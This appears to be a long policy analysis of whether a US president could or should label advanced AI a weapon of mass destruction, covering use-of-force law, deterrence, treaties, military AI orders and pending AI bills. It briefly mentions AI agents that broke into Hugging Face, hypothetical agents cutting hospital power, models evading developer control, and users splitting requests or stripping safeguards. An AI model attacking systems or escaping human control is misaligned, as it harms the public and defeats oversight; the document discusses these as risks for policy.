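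The operation easily passed the test of scale. The United States fired 105 missiles, which all landed within minutes. It sent no ground troops, and its aircraft stayed out of Syrian airspace. The planners also chose targets where strikes were unlikely to kill Russians, which reduced the chance of a wider war.

Suppose AI agents running in a foreign data centre are shutting down American hospitals. A missile strike on the data centre could pass the first half of this test without a WMD label, because the lawyers' list of accepted interests begins with protecting American people and property. Escalation would be a bigger obstacle, because the Office of Legal Counsel considers the risk that a first strike will grow into a larger conflict. A strike on a data centre in China could start a war between two nuclear-armed countries.

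The national-interest test rules out very little. A commentator in Executive Functions' *Does It Matter That the Administration Prepared a Legal Opinion on Venezuela?* called it "meaningless". In December 2025, the same office approved the operation to remove Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, 11 days before it took place. According to the AP's *Trump administration lawyers blessed US operation to remove Maduro from power* (2026), the lawyers again found "important national interests" and concluded that the operation would not be a war "in the constitutional sense". A president who can get such an opinion has little need for a WMD label to justify using force.

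Congress's own authorisations can also stay in force after the reasons for them have gone. In the 2018 opinion, the lawyers cited the 2002 Iraq resolution as part of the legal basis for fighting the Islamic State group in Syria, long after the search for Iraq's weapons had failed. Congress repealed the resolution only in December 2025. If Congress ever authorised force against "AI weapons", it would do well to include an expiry date.

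International law is stricter. Unless the Security Council or the country concerned agrees, a government can generally use force abroad only to defend itself against an armed attack. Bloomberg Government's *Trump OLC's Punt on the Global Legal Case for Venezuela Matters* describes stopping the use of WMD as another possible ground, and cites the 2018 strikes on Syria, which Britain and France joined. But Syria had used chemical weapons, so that precedent wouldn't cover a strike on a laboratory that was only training a model, even if the president had declared the model a WMD.

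If AI agents killed hospital patients, the government could argue self-defence without mentioning WMD. Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, said in 2012 that a cyberattack causing deaths or major destruction could count as a use of force. The government would still have to show who was responsible and that the attack was serious enough to justify self-defence.

### Did the fentanyl label justify strikes on boats?

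On 2 September 2025, more than three months before Trump designated fentanyl a WMD, the US military began attacking boats that it said were carrying drugs. By mid-July 2026 it had hit 67 boats and killed 221 people, according to *Killing Spree* (Isacson and Walsh, 2026), a report for a human rights group that calls the strikes murder. The campaign was still under way on 30 November, when a strike killed six people (Ceder, 2026, *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist*).

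The administration has publicly defended its strikes on alleged drug boats by calling certain cartels terrorist organisations, rather than by calling drugs a weapon of mass destruction. It has also told Congress that the United States is in an armed conflict with these cartels, and claimed self-defence. *The U.S. Military Targets and Destroys Alleged Narcotics Trafficking Vessels* (2026), a report in the American Journal of International Law, finds these arguments very weak, because selling drugs isn't an armed attack and a terrorist designation doesn't authorise killing. Two weeks before the fentanyl order, the White House press secretary was still citing the terrorist designation to justify the strikes, according to Fox News' *White House says US was within legal right to order second strike* (2025).

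A secret Office of Legal Counsel memo on the strikes, written in September 2025, does describe fentanyl as a potential chemical weapons threat, people familiar with it told the Wall Street Journal (AllSides, *Secret U.S. Memo Authorizing Drug-Boat Strikes Cites Chemical Weapon Threat*, 2025). But the memo's main argument is that the terrorist designation makes the cartels lawful targets, according to the same Journal report, quoted in Raw Story's *Trump lawyers shock with claim fentanyl is a chemical weapon*. The Intercept (2025) adds that the lawyers treated the drugs on board as military targets because selling them raises money. That reasoning would apply equally to cocaine.

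The public still can't check these accounts. The American Civil Liberties Union has sued for the memo, and a court has rejected most of the government's reasons for keeping it secret. But the two sides were still arguing in November 2026, according to the ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration's Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes*.

No public legal defence of the strikes since December 2025 seems to depend on the WMD designation. The designation would fit the facts badly, since the Drug Enforcement Administration has no information that Venezuela is a source of fentanyl, as Isacson and Walsh note. According to Brookings, officials had almost announced the designation in the spring of 2025, before the first boat was hit, so the timing doesn't suggest that they invented it for the strikes.

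The label could still help a president justify force in a future case. Del Terzo and Dunne suggest that a president might combine it with the 2018 Syria opinion to claim that attacking fentanyl producers abroad serves the national interest. Tess Bridgeman, a former National Security Council lawyer, says in The Marshall Project's *What Trump's Orders on Marijuana and Fentanyl Actually Do* that no label can "make the use of military force lawful when it plainly is not". She is right about international law, but the test that executive branch lawyers apply is so loose that a label might decide a close case.

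The political scientist Brendan Green told Jacobson (2025), of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, that the designation could be a "political hook for military action". A designation of AI could be used in the same way, giving a president a familiar phrase to explain to the public why American missiles had hit a foreign data centre.

### Threats of retaliation

Declaratory policy is what a government says in advance about how it would respond to an attack. In Bush's *National Strategy to Combat Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), the best-known American statement about WMD, the United States "reserves the right to respond with overwhelming force" if anyone uses WMD against the country, its forces abroad or its allies. This wording leaves the government free to decide against such a response, though people sometimes call it a promise.

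Later presidents set out their policy in nuclear posture reviews, which explain what American nuclear weapons are for. The latest review published as of the start of 2026 was from 2022. The table compares how these documents would apply to two attacks by a foreign government.

| Document | Relevant policy | A virus made with AI's help | AI agents cut power to hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 strategy | Overwhelming force is possible after the use of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons | Covered | Not covered |
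| 2010 review | Most countries without nuclear weapons would face a "devastating" conventional response to chemical or biological attacks, not a nuclear one | Covered | Not mentioned |
| 2018 review | Nuclear use is possible after "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", including attacks on civilians or infrastructure | Covered if severe enough | Covered if severe enough |
| 2022 review | Nuclear weapons also deter "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks" | Probably covered if severe enough | Possibly covered if severe enough |

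The policy now depends less on the type of weapon and more on the size of the harm. A foreign government that used AI to black out half the country could therefore already face overwhelming retaliation, and calling AI a WMD would add little. In the 2010 review, the United States also promised to hold accountable anyone who helped terrorists get or use WMD, including by "providing expertise". A foreign laboratory that knowingly let terrorists use its best AI model to make a virus would fit that description fairly well.

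Threats of retaliation would not have helped against the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because such threats deter only those who can hear them and want to avoid retaliation. Criminals who hide behind hacked computers in several countries are also hard to deter, because it may be unclear whom to retaliate against.

A WMD label could make American threats less believable. If all harmful uses of AI fell under the 2002 wording, the government would seem to be threatening overwhelming force over a ransomware attack on a dental office. In *The Commitment Trap* (2000), Scott Sagan described the opposite danger, that hints of nuclear retaliation for chemical or biological attacks might push a president into using nuclear weapons just to avoid looking weak. A president can reduce both problems by describing the harm that would bring a response, such as mass deaths, without naming the technology.

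### Would American AI have to leave orbit?

Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from putting into orbit any objects carrying "nuclear weapons or any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction", but the treaty doesn't define "weapons of mass destruction". Whether the term covers AI has some practical importance, because companies have begun to put AI computers in space. In November 2025 a start-up called Starcloud launched a satellite with an advanced Nvidia chip, on which it later ran a language model.

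If AI were a WMD under the Outer Space Treaty, a satellite carrying AI would be illegal. The treaty makes no exception for a country's own WMD, even if they operate safely. Under a very broad definition of AI, the ban would cover even a weather satellite that uses machine learning to sort its pictures.

But a president can't change a treaty's meaning by relabeling a technology at home. Under the usual rules of interpretation, a treaty's words have their ordinary meaning in light of its purpose, and later practice counts mainly when it shows that the parties agree on that meaning. More than a hundred countries have joined this treaty, and they haven't agreed that AI is a WMD. The UN's 1948 definition is the obvious guide to the phrase. It covers future weapons comparable in destructive effect to the weapons it lists, so it doesn't cover a satellite that runs a chatbot, which isn't a weapon.

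A satellite carrying AI designed to kill on a huge scale would be a more serious case. The treaty covers only what a country places in orbit, so it wouldn't cover attack agents in a data centre in Virginia just because their commands passed through a satellite.

A designation that covered only "illicit AI", as the fentanyl order covers only illicit fentanyl, would exclude lawful American satellites. If it covered all frontier models, China or Russia could accuse the United States of breaking Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty by its own definition. The accusation would probably be wrong in law, but it would be embarrassing to answer.

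The United States also has a reason to define WMD narrowly. American officials have accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites. In April 2024 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution, drafted by the United States and Japan, that would have reaffirmed the duty to keep WMD out of orbit. Washington would find it harder to press that complaint if Moscow could reply that, by Washington's own definition, American companies had already put WMD in orbit.

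The Seabed Treaty of 1971 similarly bans weapons of mass destruction from the ocean floor more than 12 nautical miles from the coast, along with structures "specifically designed for storing, testing or using such weapons". Microsoft has tested an underwater data centre off Scotland, but an ordinary data centre on the seabed isn't specifically designed for weapons, even if somebody could misuse a model stored in it.

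### Resolution 1540

Security Council Resolution 1540, from 2004, names nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery, rather than using the open-ended term "weapons of mass destruction". It requires every UN member to refrain from helping terrorists and other non-state groups get these weapons, to make it illegal for such groups to have them, and to control the materials used to make them. A president couldn't add AI to this list. The Council would have to pass a new resolution, which either China or Russia could veto.

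The resolution is more relevant to AI than the space treaty because it covers tools that help people make weapons. Its definition of "related materials" includes technology that could be used to design or produce one of the three kinds of weapon, if a treaty or a country's own export control list covers that technology. If the Commerce Department put the weights of a virus-designing model on its list because of the biological danger, the United States could argue that the resolution required controls on them. Other countries could object that they had never agreed to this, particularly if the model wasn't on their own lists.

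Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a statement that AI helps people make weapons of mass destruction might have more effect than a statement that AI is itself such a weapon. The convention requires its members to prevent anyone on their territory from making biological weapons. If a president announced that American chatbots were helping people to make them, other governments could ask what the United States was doing about it. The statement wouldn't create a new duty, but American diplomats would find it hard to claim that nobody had known of the danger.

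### When a leader's words bind a country

A public statement alone can create a legal duty between countries. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the Pacific. While the cases were pending, the French president and other officials said publicly that the tests would end after 1974. In the *Nuclear Tests* judgments of December 1974, the court held that these statements bound France, although nobody had signed anything or promised anything in return. The court therefore did not decide whether the tests had been lawful.

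The court hasn't treated every such remark as binding. In 1975 the president of Mali told a news agency that he would accept a commission's ruling on a border dispute, even if it put the border through his capital. In 1986 the court decided that his remark hadn't bound Mali, partly because the two sides could have made a normal agreement if they had wanted one.

In 2006 the UN's International Law Commission, a group of legal experts, drew on past cases to write ten guiding principles on when a country's statements bind it. A statement can bind a country if someone with authority makes it publicly and shows an intention to be bound. Heads of state have that authority. The statement can be oral, but it must be clear and specific, and in case of doubt it should be read narrowly. It can't impose duties on other countries without their consent.

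"AI is a weapon of mass destruction" fails this test because it contains no promise. A president who told the UN "the United States will never place AI-controlled weapons in orbit" would come much closer to meeting it. A threat to destroy foreign laboratories that stole American models would be clear enough, but it is hard to see which country would be entitled to demand that the president carry it out.

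A US president's promise about AI would be difficult to enforce in any case. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, so another country would usually need a treaty that gives the court jurisdiction over the dispute. Concern for its reputation would probably hold the US government to the promise more than the risk of a court ruling would.

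### The June 2026 order on military AI

Any WMD designation would also have to coexist with Trump's existing orders to the armed forces. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June, directs military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to give their staff wide access to the best frontier models "without delay". In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House.

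The memorandum replaced a Biden-era one, and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the change as a shift in priority from careful governance to fast adoption. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, accuses Trump of paying only "lip service" to constitutional rights. The memorandum does require AI systems to be reliable and controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor and correct them. It also gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days to update the department's policy on autonomous weapons, with yearly reviews after that.

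Under another clause, no company may have the ability to disable or secretly change an AI system that the military depends on. A company that discovered its model was dangerous might therefore be unable to switch off the military's copy without the government's agreement. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. These provisions look like a response to the quarrel with Anthropic.

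A country can call something a WMD and still keep it, as the United States does with nuclear weapons. But very few people can handle those weapons, and only the president can order their use. If Trump designated all frontier AI a WMD without changing the memorandum, officials would still have orders to spread a WMD through the government as fast as they could. A foreign government could also describe any American military operation planned with AI as a WMD attack.

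A narrower designation would avoid most of this conflict. The government could call stolen or criminally used models WMD while buying lawful ones for its own analysts. An enabling statement would cause no conflict, since the Pentagon can use AI to plan its logistics and still worry that a terrorist might use it to make a virus.

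## The case for and against the label, and the alternatives to it

Most people who want governments to treat advanced AI like a WMD think that it could do harm on a similar scale, and that governments can reuse what they learned from decades of controlling nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Neither belief is a claim about statutes, and someone can hold both without wanting a president to announce that AI is a WMD.

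### Who has made the case

The State Department paid Gladstone AI, a small company, to study the dangers of advanced AI. The company spoke with about 200 people in governments, cloud companies and AI laboratories, and concluded in its 2024 report that AI was creating "WMD-like" and "WMD-enabling" risks, according to Claims Journal's *Government Commissioned Report*. "WMD-enabling" corresponds to an enabling statement. "WMD-like" is close to a weapon statement, but it implies that AI is not itself a WMD.

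Gladstone AI worried that thieves could steal models from poorly guarded American laboratories, and that a laboratory could lose control of its own system. Loss of control looked more speculative in 2024, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The company proposed interim safeguards such as export controls, then a new regulatory agency backed by law, and finally international agreements. That plan depends much more on Congress than on the label. The State Department funded the report, but that didn't make it government policy.

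Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, made a fuller argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that the usual comparisons with electricity or the printing press miss the danger to national security. It compares AI instead with nuclear, chemical and biological technology, which can also be used for both civilian purposes and mass killing. It calls on governments to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states by controlling chips, guarding model weights and making companies block misuse.

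Hendrycks and colleagues proposed that the great powers deter one another, an arrangement they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. When one country seems close to building an AI far more capable than anyone else's, its rivals fear that it will either dominate them or lose control of the system. They therefore threaten to sabotage the project by hacking the training run or, at worst, bombing the data centre. If every country expects this, none has much reason to race ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues said the leading AI powers are already in this position.

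The analogy with nuclear deterrence is weak in an important way. Deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, which is usually hard to miss, whereas sabotage of an AI project has to come before the breakthrough. A government must therefore judge from outside how close its rival is, and a data centre training a decisive new model may look much like one answering customers' questions. Hendrycks and colleagues recommended clear warnings about escalation, more openness about data centres, and building them far from cities. These precautions are sensible, but a mistaken guess could still start a war between nuclear powers.

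Demetrius Floudas, a lawyer who advises on technology policy, went further in *Advanced AI should be treated similar to Weapons of Mass Destruction*, an interview with Johannes C. He wants a treaty to ban for-profit development of AI more capable than today's and move all such research to an international agency. The agency would have unlimited inspection powers and could use military force against violators, with the backing of the UN Security Council.

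Floudas compared this agency to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities but doesn't own the world's nuclear research and can't send troops. His plan is closer to the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed that an international body own or control all dangerous atomic work. The Soviet Union rejected that plan when only the United States had the bomb. Several countries now have strong AI companies, and the United States and China can both veto Security Council resolutions.

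Floudas answered "Categorically not" when asked whether countries would obey his treaty. He expects thousands of secret state programmes, but thinks the treaty would at least keep companies and criminals out. That argument is reasonable, since an imperfect ban can still reduce a danger. But the treaty would leave the most powerful AI with secretive governments, which conflicts with its aim of making AI safer.

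### Chips, weights and safeguards

The comparison with WMD is most useful when it is specific. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb. They compare model weights to other sensitive information, such as a weapon design, and a model's safeguards to the checks that DNA companies run on orders for genetic material.

Advanced AI chips fit the comparison with nuclear material fairly well because they are hard to make and most come from a few factories in Taiwan. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments track shipments, keep inventories and add features that report a chip's location, much as inspectors account for uranium. Leicht and Phillips-Robins add that chip exports are hard to undo because a government may have no way to recover chips that have left the country.

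The IAEA uses eight kilograms of plutonium as the approximate amount needed for a first bomb, but nobody can give inspectors an equivalent number of chips, because training keeps getting more efficient. Running a finished model also takes far fewer chips than training one, so a thief with stolen weights could run the model on too little hardware for any inspector to notice.

Losing a model's weights is more dangerous than losing the design of a nuclear warhead, because a thief can rent the computers to run the model, while a terrorist with the warhead design still needs plutonium. Comparing weights to weapon designs therefore understates the need for good security at AI companies.

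It also suggests how hard secrecy would be once information is out. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after other publications printed similar information. Some AI developers publish their models' weights, and competitors catch up without stealing anything. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports a mid-2026 evaluation that put a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek roughly three to six months behind the Western frontier in general ability and cybersecurity risk. Perfect security at American laboratories might therefore delay competitors by months rather than decades.

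AI safeguards have a similar purpose to DNA screening. A company that makes DNA to order can compare each request with known pathogens and refuse the dangerous ones, and an AI company can refuse dangerous questions. The AI company has the harder job because it can't check a question against a list of viruses as it could a genetic sequence, and the same question about growing cells could come from a student or someone planning to kill people. A customer can also split a dangerous request into parts that look harmless. If the weights are public, the user can remove the safeguards altogether.

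DNA screening may be the better way to stop an attacker, whichever AI model the attacker used. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind seem to agree, at least in part. Transformer reports that they signed a letter in June 2026 urging Congress to make it compulsory.

### AI is useful for almost everything

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked at the Pentagon, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that AI is more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a weapon. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, made a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They pointed out that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or fraud. They would put more of the defence where the harm happens,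 such as in email filters.

Supporters of the WMD comparison can fairly reply to Horowitz that AI's usefulness is no reason to leave it uncontrolled, because governments already control dangerous things that have ordinary uses. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics. The Chemical Weapons Convention permits those factories, but it requires governments to declare the larger ones and allows inspectors to visit.

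But the convention treats phosgene as a weapon only when someone intends it for a forbidden purpose. Treating AI the same way would mean calling a model a weapon only when an attacker has it, and regulating it under a milder name otherwise. The phosgene comparison therefore supports regulating AI like a dangerous chemical much better than it supports calling every frontier model a WMD. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, would be "not merely a new weapon" but a way to speed up the invention of other weapons.

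### Copies spread

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to nonproliferation, the policy of keeping a technology in few hands. They argue that too many people know how to build AI models, and that the cost of building one at a given level of ability keeps falling. They also worry that if a government relies on keeping a model secret and the secret gets out, everyone else may have done little to prepare.

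The best reply is that a delay can be useful. Leicht and Phillips-Robins note that after Anthropic held back Mythos, companies such as Mozilla used a private version to find and fix flaws in their software. A head start of a few weeks may have been enough. The reply is weaker for biology, because a country can't develop vaccines, stockpile masks and build a system for spotting outbreaks in a few weeks. A delay of three to six months would help software companies a lot but hospitals only a little, unless the hospitals had started preparing years earlier.

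Nonproliferation and preparation are therefore compatible. A government can guard the weights of the most dangerous models while assuming that similar models will soon be public. It shouldn't treat a WMD designation as a substitute for preparing.

### Would the label wear out?

Al Mauroni's conditions for a WMD, which Hatch borrowed for his proposal on cyber weapons, include that it was designed as a weapon and that an international convention treats it as a WMD. General-purpose AI models meet neither condition. If officials drop both for AI, they will find it harder to insist on them when someone wants to add the next frightening technology.

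Expanding "weapon of mass destruction" to include an app that children use for homework would blur the definition and also make the phrase carry less shame. Most governments regard using nerve gas as shameful, and that attitude restrains some leaders who might otherwise find it useful. A taboo is hard to maintain against something so widely used, and ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in 2026, according to Transformer.

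Supporters of the label could reply that people created the existing taboos deliberately. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price traced the special status of gas partly to the 1899 Hague conference, where governments renounced poison gas shells before any army had used them in a major war. On this view, governments should condemn a weapon before armies come to depend on it.

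The history is only partly encouraging, since armies still used gas on a huge scale in the First World War. It also supports a narrow taboo, because the governments at The Hague condemned a particular kind of shell rather than chemistry as a whole. A president could follow that example by condemning AI agents designed to cut off hospitals' power, without broadening the meaning of WMD.

### Who would be in charge?

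Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that intelligence agencies and the military will take over AI policy if civilian agencies lack the staff and expertise to respond to a crisis. Security agencies know their own fields, but they tend towards secrecy and central control, and have little experience of regulating American businesses. They might test models in secret, leaving companies and outside researchers few ways to challenge the results. Executives might then hesitate to report a dangerous discovery, for fear of what the government would do with it. Leicht and Phillips-Robins weren't writing about a WMD designation, but one would surely push AI policy towards control by the security agencies.

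Encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders can't read them, is a precedent. Until 1996 the US government listed strong encryption software, the same technology that now protects ordinary online shopping, as a munition, along with guns and missiles. Phil Zimmermann spent about three years under criminal investigation after copies of his free email encryption program spread abroad, but prosecutors never charged him.

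The case for involving security agencies is still strong for weapons knowledge. A civilian office can't easily check whether a chatbot gives correct answers about nuclear warheads, because the correct answers are secret. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American warheads, to build a filter for dangerous nuclear questions. But they did this without a designation, and the work covered one narrow subject.

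Military and intelligence agencies could also be put in charge without the label. Trump's June 2026 order on testing already gave the NSA a central role. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, objected that classifying the details of a supposedly voluntary system was "egregious", and that the order was a step towards requiring licences for AI models. Transformer quoted both Ball and Dave Kasten, another policy specialist, who thought the review period was a "reasonable compromise".

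### Measures that don't need the label

Governments can regulate the dangers of AI without deciding whether it is a WMD. The main American attempts differ a lot in whom they bind and how much they require.

| Measure | Who has to act | What it requires | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's 2023 order | Companies training the largest models | Reports to the government on training, security and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
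| Trump's June 2026 order | Developers that volunteer, and federal agencies | Early government access to models that are very good at hacking | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large companies | Published safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Similar safety plans and faster incident reports | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
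| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Frontier developers, with more duties for larger ones | Risk plans, independent audits and incident reports | Introduced in the House in July 2026, not law |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Everyone | No superintelligence, and a pause in advanced AI development | Introduced in September 2026, not law |

Biden's order used the term "dual-use foundation model" for a broadly useful model that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The model also had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights. The order gave three examples of such risks: helping non-experts make CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control.

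That describes the danger better than any of the four statutory definitions of a WMD, because it covers both a chatbot that coaches a terrorist and an agent that attacks without orders. It also included models whose developers had added safeguards, which settles a difficult question for anyone drafting a designation. The main gap was that a small model that was very good at designing viruses could fall below the parameter threshold. The order was also politically weak, lasting only until Trump returned to office.

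### Voluntary testing

Trump's order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells the NSA director to decide how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order rules out using this part to create compulsory licensing.

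The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists several ways the scheme could fail. Major developers might decline to take part, the NSA might define the covered models too narrowly, or reviewers might need more time. Earlier plans had allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq. Storing details of powerful models on federal systems would also give hackers a reason to attack those systems.

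A more basic limitation, for anyone worried about WMD, is that the order focuses on hacking rather than biology. It also concentrates on the period before release, although a developer may use a dangerous model internally for weeks before then. Kasten noted that Anthropic's staff had used Mythos for about a month before the government knew about it.

Participation may be less voluntary than it sounds. Mondaq suggests that companies could feel compelled to join because refusing would hurt their reputations and attract scrutiny. The letter that forced Anthropic's models offline, ten days after Trump signed the order, must have added to that pressure. Such pressure might work in practice, but a company that complies because it fears an unpredictable letter has fewer protections than one that complies with a clear law.

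### The state laws

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, uses the category of "catastrophic risk", which covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades its developer's control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce these risks. They normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger.

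New York's RAISE Act is similar but allows only 72 hours for reporting. Neither law requires a company to get permission before releasing a model. They mainly require developers to write down their safety plans, follow them and report when something goes wrong. A developer with a poor plan could therefore comply, though it would have to publish the plan. Illinois legislators went further in 2026 with SB 315, which requires outside auditors to check whether companies follow their plans, according to Transformer.

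The Trump administration opposes state regulation of AI. The Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). But an executive order can't repeal a state law, so the California and New York laws will stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

### The two bills in Congress

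In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a three-year block on state laws on developing AI models, in exchange for stronger federal oversight (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Under their draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, auditors would judge both whether a company's precautions were good enough and whether the company followed them. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the auditors and get $100 million a year.

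Transformer called the draft the most serious AI safety bill yet, but several safety groups opposed it. They objected mostly to the loss of state power, since Congress had passed nothing comparable and might never strengthen whatever it did pass. Supporters answered that the country may not have time to wait for a better bill.

In July Obernolte introduced a separate bill drawn from the draft, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. Its duties grow with a company's size. The highest tier covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The bill uses California's thresholds for a catastrophic risk, which are harm to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. It lists cyber weapons alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear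 weapons, so it covers help with an attack on hospitals' power supply, which would fall outside every federal definition of a WMD.

The bill would also allow emergency orders that last up to 90 days and can be renewed, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*. Anyone who wilfully broke one could face ten years in prison, and civil penalties could reach $10 million per violation per day. A law like this would have given government lawyers a much stronger legal basis for restricting Anthropic's models than a regulation about foreign military spies.

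LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September. On 17 September, Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that none of the AI bills approved by committees had reached the House floor. There is no obvious public record of the FRONTIER Act moving since. The FRONTIER Act and the Sanders-Casar bill will each lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

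*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, comes closest to treating AI like a nuclear weapon in law. According to their summary, people who break the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". They compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but it is milder, since the Atomic Energy Act sets a minimum of 25 years for unauthorised work on an atomic weapon.

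Their bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules. The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligent system. But the summary defines superintelligence to include AI that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some models already on sale arguably meet that description. Someone designating AI a WMD would face the same problem of definition, but Congress could at least debate and change the bill's wording before anybody went to prison.

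### Preparing for attacks

All these measures regulate AI developers, so they do little about a foreign model whose weights are already public. Leicht and Phillips-Robins recommend defences that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as DNA screening, early detection of new pathogens, and stockpiles of protective equipment. Trump's June order takes a modest step of this kind against cyberattacks by telling officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

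These defences need money more than new legal categories, and the June order relies on funds Congress has already provided. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury hadn't specifically requested 2027 funding for the order's new clearinghouse, which is supposed to coordinate the repair of software flaws. To protect hospitals from AI agents, a president could start by asking Congress for that funding.
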